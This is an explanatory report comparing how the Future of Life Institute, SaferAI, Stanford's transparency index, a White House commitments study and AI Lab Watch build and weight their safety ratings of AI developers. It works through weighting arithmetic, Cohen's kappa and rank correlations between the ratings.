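# Comparing the safety ratings that different evaluators give to AI developers

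## What is being rated, and when are two ratings comparable?

AI safety ratings are scores or grades that outside organisations, called evaluators, give to the companies building the most capable AI systems or to the systems themselves. Early examples date from 2023. Regulators, investors and firms that buy AI products can now choose from several, which are expressed as letters, percentages or test results. A company rating covers a developer as a whole, based on its policies, disclosures and conduct. A model test score comes from running a safety test on one AI model.

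Evaluators can rate the same company very differently, as Meta's ratings show. SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, rates safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports SaferAI's scores of 22% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ranked the two companies in the opposite order in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. It gave Google DeepMind a C, with a score of 2.08 out of 4.3, and Meta a D, with 1.10. Two years earlier, academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored company policies, giving Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%.

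The evaluators that gave Google DeepMind 75% and, two years later, 20% may have been rating different things. The two scores are therefore not enough to conclude that the company became much less safe or that one of the evaluators made a mistake.

### Four things called safety

SaferAI rates only a developer's written policies, which are promises about what it will do. It leaves out research papers and model cards (a company's descriptions of a model's tests and limits), partly because large companies publish more of them and would gain an advantage.

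Disclosures are what a company tells outsiders, such as whether it reports serious incidents or publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates disclosures. Conduct is what the company does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and how it treats employees who raise concerns. The last thing rated is the measured behaviour of one model, such as how often it gives in to harmful requests. These results apply to a particular version of the model. FLI's December 2025 edition assessed Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a note that the assessment did not reflect the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

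In practice, a developer's ratings on these objects can differ. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI would gain credit for the commitment in a rating of its policies but lose credit for the breach in a rating of its conduct. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta a C- on safety frameworks and Alibaba Cloud, which has published no framework, a D-. The two grades were reversed on current harms, a domain that relies heavily on model test scores.

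FLI's overall grade averages across all of these objects, so it is a broad summary of a company but a poor guide to any one product. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

### Who issues ratings

Nonprofits produce the best-known company ratings, including FLI's and SaferAI's. One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, built another, AI Lab Watch. Universities rate both companies and models. Stanford, for example, runs a transparency index for companies and safety benchmarks for models.

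Government institutes mostly evaluate models rather than companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models, and it has also analysed what companies' frameworks have in common without scoring them. Commercial vendors such as Cisco also test models. FLI used robustness results from both Cisco and the UK institute until its December 2025 edition, when it dropped them because FLI had no protocol for repeating the tests on newer models. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, publishes report cards on single models for firms deciding which models their staff may use.

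### How an evaluator builds a rating

Whoever issues it, a rating takes five steps to build, and two evaluators can part ways at any of them.

1. The evaluator picks a construct, the property it means to measure. SaferAI's is the quality of risk management in a written framework. FLI's is much wider: how responsibly a company develops and deploys advanced AI.
2. It breaks the construct into indicators, the items it will score, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy. SaferAI has 65 of these and FLI had 35 in December 2025.
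3. It gathers evidence up to a cut-off date. FLI adds a company survey to the public record, which Meta left unanswered in 2025 and answered in 2026.
4. It applies a scoring rule that turns evidence into marks. SaferAI's scorers give 0% where a framework never mentions a criterion, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and so on up to 100%. FLI's expert reviewers read the evidence and choose a letter.
5. It combines the marks, giving each a weight (its share of the total), and reports the result on a final scale.

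The usual way to combine marks is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

S is the company's score, n the number of indicators or groups of indicators, xᵢ the company's mark on item i, and wᵢ the weight of that item.

Readers can check SaferAI's arithmetic using a one-page table of its marks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025. The table covers risk identification, which makes up a quarter of SaferAI's total score and has three parts: known risks (weighted 40%), the search for unknown risks (20%) and risk modelling (40%), which means tracing how a danger could lead to harm. Meta's marks were 13%, 0% and 69%, so its risk identification score was 0.40 × 13 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 69 = 32.8, which SaferAI rounded to 33%. Google DeepMind's marks of 18%, 0% and 25% came to 17%.

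Google DeepMind did better on known risks and far worse on modelling, so only a large change in the weights would put it ahead. If the weight on unknown risks stays at 20%, the weight on modelling has to fall from 40% to about 8%. When two companies' marks are closer together, a modest change in the weights can reverse their order. No experiment can show which weights are right, and SaferAI sets them according to its own view of what matters for effective risk management.

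Some ratings depart from the formula in places. For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two marks, so a company can earn full credit through either its own checks or a third party's. FLI sets no weights within a domain and lets each reviewer decide what counts most. It then averages the reviewers' grades in each of six domains, and averages the domains. This averaging implies weights that nobody chose individually. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four under existential safety counts for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten under information sharing for under 2%.

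### Three strengths of comparability

"Comparable" can mean three things, in rising order of strength.

If two ratings put companies in the same order, that is enough for a reader who only wants to know which company is ahead. A stricter requirement is that a given difference means the same on both ratings. Celsius and Fahrenheit meet this requirement, because a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is always a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The strictest requirement is that the scores are interchangeable, so that a reader could replace one evaluator's score with the other's and lose nothing, as with readings from two good thermometers of the same make.

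The late-2025 results for four companies show how quickly the requirements start to fail.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.08) |
| Meta | 22% | D (1.10) |

Both columns rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, and Google DeepMind is 13 points behind OpenAI. In FLI's index, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No linear conversion, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, can therefore turn one column into the other, even for these three companies. When Meta is included, the order differs too.

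Converting scores to percentages of the maximum does not make ratings from different evaluators comparable. Google DeepMind's 2.08 out of 4.3 becomes 48%, but that rating and SaferAI's 20% still differ in what is measured, the evidence used and the scoring rule. Even one evaluator's scores may not be comparable over time. SaferAI used to grade out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reserved the word "strong" for grades above 4.

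### What letters and percentages can carry

What a difference between two ratings means depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured.

Letter grades are ordinal. A B is better than a C, but the step from C to B may not be as large as the step from B to A. Letters can also hide large differences in score and exaggerate small ones. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ although their scores differed by 0.36, while DeepSeek (1.02) got a D and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) got a D-, a difference of only 0.04. By July 2026, OpenAI's score had fallen from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C because the boundary is 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

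To average its letter grades, FLI has to treat the numbers behind them as an interval scale. This assumption can change how companies rank. Suppose one company earns an A and a D, and another earns a B and a C. With the usual values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they tie at 2.5. An evaluator who counted an A as 5 would put the first company ahead, and one who counted a D as 0.5 would put the second ahead, even if both agreed on every letter grade.

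SaferAI's final percentages are closer to an ordinal scale than they look. Its scorers choose among seven levels (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%), each with a verbal description. Stelling and colleagues reasonably defend the uneven steps by arguing that judgements in the middle range are coarser than those near the ends. But it is still the evaluator's choice to count a move from 25% to 50% as worth two and a half times a move from 0% to 10%.

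An attack success rate is another kind of percentage, found by counting how many attempts to elicit forbidden output from a model succeed. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed on one model and 20 of 100 on another, the ten-point difference is ten successful attempts. That difference could change with other attempts or a different judge, and it doesn't measure how much danger the ten attempts represent.

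### Reliability and validity

How far a comparison can be trusted also depends on whether the ratings are reliable and valid. A rating is reliable if another scorer or panel would give the same score from the same evidence. It is valid if it measures what the evaluator claims it measures. A rating can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilos too high.

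Readers need to know how reliable ratings are to tell which differences are worth noticing, and company ratings give them little to judge this by. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four parts of the rating and a second scored the fourth. Two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This probably improves the scores, but the final figures don't show how much independent scorers would have differed. Readers can't see how much the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reviewers differed either, because FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. Between its last two editions, two reviewers left, one joined, and FLI added two indicators, so OpenAI's score could easily have fallen by 0.03 without any change at OpenAI.

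The larger change in Meta's mark for risk identification is also hard to interpret. The mark fell from 33% in the July 2025 table to 23% in the version based on frameworks as of October 2025, with the same weights on the three parts. Meta may have changed its text, or the scorers may have read the same text more strictly. Only the second would be a failure of reliability, and to find out, new scorers would have to mark one unchanged document.

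Whether a rating is valid depends on what it claims to measure. There is a good case for using SaferAI's percentage to measure what companies have put in writing, but a much weaker case for using it to measure how safe they are. SaferAI concedes that firms may be doing more, or less, internally than their frameworks suggest. FLI makes the broader claim, which requires more evidence, but it acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. A careless company with a good policy team might score fairly well, while a careful but secretive one would score badly.

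Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may be relying on the same company documents. FLI and SaferAI both rely heavily on what companies publish, and FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains, though FLI's own reviewers do the scoring. If a developer overstates its precautions, both ratings will tend to rise.

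## How do the main company ratings arrive at their scores?

Everyone who rates companies has to use judgement, but at different stages. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) use most of theirs when they grade. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a hundred yes-or-no questions. Its researchers use much of their judgement earlier, when they write the questions, which leaves the scorers less to decide. Fixed questions make scoring more consistent, but the choice of questions can affect a company's score as much as any reviewer's opinion.

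### A panel that grades whole domains

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the broadest of the main company ratings. FLI publishes it twice a year, and the fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. FLI chose them by looking at the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and at whether companies were still investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

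The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests that the company ran, or let outsiders run, on its flagship models, and rewards for people who find flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmark results, protection against tampering, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's written policy on severe risks |
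| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | The company's legal structure (one indicator) and whistleblowing (three) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying |

The domains count equally toward a company's overall score. If a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the three whistleblowing indicators would make up 12.5% of the overall score, and the four sets of benchmark results only about 7%.

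Some of the indicators reflect contested views about what a responsible company does. Under information sharing, for example, companies can earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A developer that opposes such a ban will miss this credit however carefully it tests its models. A company that doesn't complete FLI's own survey also loses credit, as well as the chance to supply evidence on other indicators.

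FLI's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, benchmark results, assessments by independent research organisations and reports from credible news outlets. They preferred a company's own documents to second-hand accounts where they could, but relied on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. On April 20 they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing policies, and the rest covered topics such as outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

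The Future of Life Institute bases its index partly on other evaluators' work. It uses SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI gathered on safety frameworks. For existential safety, it starts from AI Lab Watch's list of research papers, then adds newer papers and companies the list leaves out. The benchmark results come from Stanford, the TrustLLM project and the Center for AI Safety.

The 2026 panel had seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer received grading sheets with the facts on each company and a description of what each grade requires. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. FLI assigned reviewers to the domains they knew best, so some domain grades average fewer than seven opinions.

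The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets its reviewers decide how to weight the indicators. Military use of AI became an indicator in 2026, and according to FLI, reviewers explicitly weighed it in their comments only for Anthropic. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had also sought defence work. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

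Chinese developers follow binding rules and government standards but publish fewer voluntary policies, which a reviewer used to American practice might mistake for carelessness. FLI therefore gave the panel a summary of Chinese AI regulation as background. It also listed the provisions of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois that correspond to its indicators. Each reviewer still had to decide how much allowance to make for differences between countries.

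FLI acknowledges several limits. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, so reviewers cannot grade it. Benchmarks miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis and damage to education. FLI also says that letting experts decide how much each factor counts makes grades harder to keep consistent. This last limit is probably the most serious for anyone comparing ratings. Without the reviewers' individual grades, outsiders cannot trace how the panel used the published evidence to reach the final grades.

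### A rubric for written policies

SaferAI's rating is much easier to retrace. It covers a narrower subject, the risk management that companies commit to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of SaferAI's paper, marks twelve companies on 65 criteria and gives the reasons for all 780 marks.

The criteria come from a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification means finding the ways a model could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation means stating how much risk the company will accept and turning that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers protective measures, such as information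 security and filters against misuse. Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

In its criteria on thresholds, SaferAI wants each company to pair a measure of danger, called a key risk indicator, with a measure of protection, called a key control indicator. For example, a company might pair a test of a model's hacking skill with a test of how well its security holds up. When the danger measure reaches its threshold, the protection measure must reach a matching one. A company that cannot manage this should pause development or deployment until it can.

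Every criterion has a checklist. One checklist requires a company to state the maximum risk it is willing to accept in each risk area. The company could give a figure for economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for chemical and biological risks, or describe a scenario instead.

Scorers then choose one of seven levels. A mark of 25% means the framework partly addresses the criterion, with few details. At 50% the company has a structured approach with important gaps, and at 75% only minor gaps remain. A company that says it "may consider" a measure gets a lower mark than one that promises it, because vague language makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise a company's plans in advance.

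SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used everything companies had made public. Stelling and colleagues now use only the frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company tried once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, which means probing a model for dangers without a fixed list. If the practice is missing from the company's current framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it continues.

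This rule also determines which companies get a score. SaferAI rated the twelve companies that published a framework after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. Six others made the same promise but published no framework, so they have no score. FLI's reviewers did grade one of these six, Mistral, and counted the missing framework against it. A company with no framework can therefore be absent from SaferAI's table, while one with a poor framework appears near the bottom.

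The percentages are also easy to misread, because they measure companies against what Stelling and colleagues describe as an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion would still score 54%. A score of 30% is therefore far from what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, but much closer to the best that companies have so far put in writing.

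SaferAI's most important limit is that it can check whether a company has described a process but can't judge whether the process is good. A company could score well for a clearly defined danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor with too little expertise. To check these things, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the protections work, which it does not have.

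The marks also depend on judgement, since the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not sharp. SaferAI had also contributed to one of the twelve frameworks, that of the technology company G42. Its main safeguard is to publish the quotations and reasoning behind each mark, along with suggestions for improvement, over 100,000 words in total. Anyone who thinks a passage deserves 50% rather than SaferAI's 25% can change the mark and recalculate the total, and although few readers will do this, the companies have good reason to.

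SaferAI's scores can also lag behind changes to the frameworks. The paper assesses Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which they and others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and the other 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use.

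Companies earn points for disclosing information publicly, regardless of what it shows. A developer gets the point for energy use by disclosing the amount, however large it is. It can get the point for risk thresholds by disclosing them, whereas SaferAI's scorers would also check whether the thresholds are measurable. A company can also earn a point for information it doesn't have if it says so and names the supplier that does.

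Every indicator counts for one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the team wrote about it. Data acquisition has twelve, or 12% of the total, while model risks have five. The groups most directly about safety, which cover risks, protective measures, monitoring after release and accountability, account for 25 points together. A company could disclose everything about its safety work and get a low score, or say little about it and still do fairly well. The index is a good guide to transparency, but it is a mistake to read it as a safety rating.

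The team has tried to leave scorers little room for interpretation on many of the questions. For 2025, it kept only nine of the previous hundred questions unchanged and made several stricter. For example, a company now gets the point for letting outsiders reproduce its risk tests only if it publishes the code and the prompts.

Company reports were one of Wan and colleagues' two sources of evidence. The team asked 23 companies to each prepare a report answering all 100 questions within four weeks, with up to two more weeks on request. Seven did so: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. A company could use its report to disclose information it had never published. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer and another said its team was too busy.

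For six companies that sent no report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public sources. They left the other ten companies out of the index. They also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources to see what each search would miss. On average, the agent missed relevant information that the researchers had found on 8 indicators per company, while the researchers had missed information that the agent found on 13. They checked the agent's findings, some of which were irrelevant, and combined the two sets. The experiment suggests that when experts gather the evidence for a rating by hand, even a careful search can miss something on about one question in eight.

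Two team members then scored every item independently and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The team sent provisional scores to all 13 companies, including those that had not taken part, and gave them a week for a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. One company gained 19.

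These are large changes on a 100-point scale. Some will have corrected mistakes, such as a document the scorers had missed. But letting companies respond also favors those that can spare staff to do so. Wan and colleagues themselves report that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

### Promises checked against public documents

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on whether they had kept these commitments. Their method comes from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, and two of them also worked on the index's 2025 edition.

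The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Much of that wording is vague, so they had to decide what would count as keeping a promise. For example, companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. A company passes if it publicly identifies such a team and its documents indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers developed some of these criteria during scoring, as they discovered where they disagreed.

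Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and analysis by outsiders. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls the information used to score it. The drawback is that a company can pass because of one good action while doing something that works against it. Meta passed on protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on Meta's platforms also prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. An FLI reviewer could have weighed the partnerships against the encryption.

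A fail means only that the search found too little evidence that a company had kept its commitment. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Some may have good reasons to withhold it, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The study is best read as a measure of which promises companies have kept according to public evidence.

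Some passes also mean little, because companies that make no audio or image models automatically satisfied the indicators on watermarking audio and images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and blame it partly on the White House, which asked much the same of companies with very different businesses.

The choice of indicators sets the weights here too. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators and so makes up 23% of the total, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two and make up 7%. The paper also gives averages that weight the eight commitments equally. Switching to this second method lowers one company's total by about nine percentage points, even though the underlying answers are the same.

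Like the transparency index, the study had two people score every item independently, so both teams can report how often their scorers agreed. Wan and colleagues put the figure at 89.4% and Wang and colleagues at 75.6%. These percentages make the scorers look more reliable than they are, because two people who answered yes or no at random would still agree fairly often. A common correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

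κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the share of items the scorers agreed on, and pₑ is the share they would have agreed on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In the White House study, about 53% of the final answers were yes. Two people who each said yes that often at random would agree on 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%, of the items, which makes kappa about 0.51. In the transparency index, about 31% of the answers were yes before the companies responded, which makes chance agreement about 57% and kappa about 0.75. Both kappa values are approximate because they assume the two scorers said yes equally often.

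The gap is large, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of it. Wang and colleagues attribute many of their disagreements to ambiguous commitments, which they could not rewrite. The transparency team, by contrast, wrote its own questions and could learn from two earlier editions. Yes-or-no scoring can therefore still be unreliable if people can reasonably disagree about what a question means.

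The study was done only once, and its evidence was already more than seven months old when it came out in August 2025. It is still a useful record of how companies treated one set of promises, but it is a poor guide to what they are doing now.

### One author's scorecard

AI Lab Watch relies on the judgement of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks from AI. His scorecard lists actions that companies could take and uses public information to score each company on them as a percentage. The criteria fall into seven weighted categories.

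Stein-Perlman (2025) weighted each criterion by how much it currently matters for safety and how much can be learned from it about a company. SaferAI weights criteria only by importance. SaferAI can therefore give a high weight to a practice that companies keep secret, such as the details of their security, and mark down a company that says nothing about it. Stein-Perlman's approach can give such a practice little weight even if it is vital, because outsiders can find out so little about it.

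Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls, adding, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". When he released a rewritten scorecard in May 2025, he said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he saw it mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. He replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find where companies differed most.

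Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI provides a written description of each of its seven levels, while readers of AI Lab Watch have to rely more on the author's judgement. Because AI Lab Watch had one author, the same person scored every company with the same priorities. But there were no other scores to compare with his to find mistakes, and the project depended on his continuing to work on it.

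He has since stopped updating the scorecard. Its last update was on September 15, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A companion site, which examined how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, last changed two weeks earlier. AI Lab Watch had described it as almost the only analysis of its kind. The scores are now more than a year old, although FLI still draws on the site's list of safety research.

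### Comparing frameworks without scoring them

An evaluator who trusts written descriptions more than scores could also leave the scores out. "Common Elements," a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes what companies' safety frameworks have in common without scoring them. Stelling and colleagues group it with analyses by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

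Describing companies' commitments without scoring them avoids several problems. Nobody has to decide whether a promise to pause development is worth more than a promise to hire an auditor, or whether a vague sentence deserves 25% or 50%. Readers who care about one kind of commitment can compare companies on it without accepting anyone else's weights. But they have to do more of the work themselves, and a description gives little help to an investor who wants to rank a dozen companies.

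An analysis of common elements also starts from what companies have already written, so it is less suited to showing what they have all left out. SaferAI's criteria come from other industries and can reveal such gaps. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies commits to a process for identifying entirely new kinds of risk.

### The design choices side by side

| Source | Construct | Indicators | Evidence | Who scores | Weights | Scale |
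|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | How responsibly a company develops and deploys AI | 37 in six domains | Public evidence and a company survey | Seven outside reviewers | Each reviewer's choice within a domain; domains count equally | Letter grades, averaged on a scale up to 4.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Quality of risk management in safety frameworks | 65 in four dimensions | Safety frameworks only | Four SaferAI researchers | SaferAI's choice; dimensions count equally | 0–100%, with seven levels per criterion |
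| Wan and colleagues | Transparency about foundation models | 100 in three domains | Reports by seven companies; the team's own searches for six | Two team members per item; companies can respond | One point per indicator | 0–100 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Publicly documented fulfilment of White House commitments | 30 under eight commitments | Companies' own public documents | Two authors per item | Equal for every indicator | 0–100% |
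| AI Lab Watch | Action to avert catastrophic risks | Criteria in seven categories | Public information | One author | The author's choice, by importance and informativeness | 0–100% |
| METR | Content of safety frameworks | Common elements, unscored | Safety frameworks | Nobody | None | None |

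## How far do the company ratings agree?

Four company ratings from 2025 have five developers in common: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table shows each company's score and its rank among the five. For the Transparency Index, it mostly shows only the rank, which is enough to compare the rankings.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) |
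|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 3rd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2nd |
| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 4th |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 14 out of 100 (5th) |

SaferAI's figures come from the retitled version of its paper, which gives Anthropic and Meta each one point less than the version quoted earlier. The Transparency Index rates Google as a whole. A sentence on the website of the Stanford centre that runs the index (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) implies that Meta finished just ahead of OpenAI. The table instead follows the paper by Wan and colleagues, which puts OpenAI ahead.

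The five companies make ten pairs. In seven of those pairs, such as Anthropic and Meta or OpenAI and xAI, the same company is ahead in all four ratings. The ratings disagree on the other three. They split two against two on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only SaferAI rates Meta above Google DeepMind, and only the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rates xAI above Meta.

The overlap leaves out some high scorers, including two companies that FLI did not rate. The technology company G42 came third of twelve in SaferAI's rating, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and IBM came first in the Transparency Index with 95 points.

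### Working out the rank correlation

A rank correlation sums up how closely two orders match. The most common version, Spearman's, starts from the difference between a company's places in the two ratings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of companies. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

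For SaferAI and FLI, the working is as follows.

| Company | Place in SaferAI | Place in FLI | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, and Meta accounts for two thirds of that total. With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/120 = 0.70.

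The table below shows the results of the same calculation for every pair of ratings. The last column shows how often two orders chosen at random would match at least as well.

| Pair of ratings | Σd² | Rank correlation | Chance of a match this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 6 | 0.70 | 12% |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.70 | 12% |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.70 | 12% |
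| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 4 | 0.80 | 7% |
| FLI and Transparency Index | 4 | 0.80 | 7% |
| AI Lab Watch and Transparency Index | 0 | 1.00 | Under 1% |

Five companies are too few to give much statistical confidence in these correlations, even though they look high. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and 14 of them would give a correlation of 0.70 or more with any fixed order, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. Researchers usually want a chance of 5% or less before they rule out coincidence, and five of the six pairs don't meet that threshold. The perfectly matched pair meets it when considered alone, but four ratings form six pairs, and the chance of at least one perfect match among them is about 5%.

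The agreement on first place is less likely to be a coincidence. If the four evaluators had each ranked the five companies at random, there would be a 1 in 125 chance that they all put the same company first. They all put Anthropic first, so they probably found a real difference between it and the other four, though the calculation can't show that the difference is in safety.

Small changes in score can also change the correlations a lot. SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, and if they swapped places, its correlation with FLI would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. FLI rates xAI 0.07 above Meta, and if those two swapped as well, the two rankings would match exactly. But SaferAI also rates Anthropic just one point above OpenAI, and reversing only that pair would lower the correlation to 0.60. The correlations therefore don't establish that FLI agrees more with AI Lab Watch, at 0.80,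 than with SaferAI.

Some pairs of ratings share more than five companies. FLI and AI Lab Watch both rated DeepSeek and put it below the other five, which raises their correlation to 0.89. FLI and the Transparency Index share seven companies, the same five plus DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their correlation falls to 0.71, mainly because FLI ranks xAI fourth of the seven and the Transparency Index ranks it last.

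AI Lab Watch's scores are from July 13, 2025, whereas FLI gathered evidence until November 8. This gap doesn't seem to explain their disagreement, because FLI's previous panel, which finished grading on July 9, put the five companies in the same order as its December panel. The correlation between AI Lab Watch's scores and FLI's grades is 0.80 with either FLI edition.

Hospital ratings give some idea of how much agreement to expect from independent evaluators. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four national rating systems in the United States, including those of U.S. News & World Report and Consumer Reports. No hospital was rated a high performer by all four. Of the 844 hospitals rated high performers by at least one system, only 10% were rated high performers by any of the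 others.

By that standard, the AI evaluators agree remarkably well about who is at the top. But their task was easier, because they were comparing a handful of companies, some of which publish a great deal about safety and some very little. The hospital evaluators had to pick the best of a great many broadly similar institutions. If AI ratings covered fifty developers, many with similar policies, agreement about the best ones might well fall.

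### Does Anthropic always come first?

OpenAI came first, with 83%, in Wang and colleagues' scores for keeping the White House commitments, while Anthropic came first in the other four ratings. Not every reasonable set of criteria would therefore put Anthropic first.

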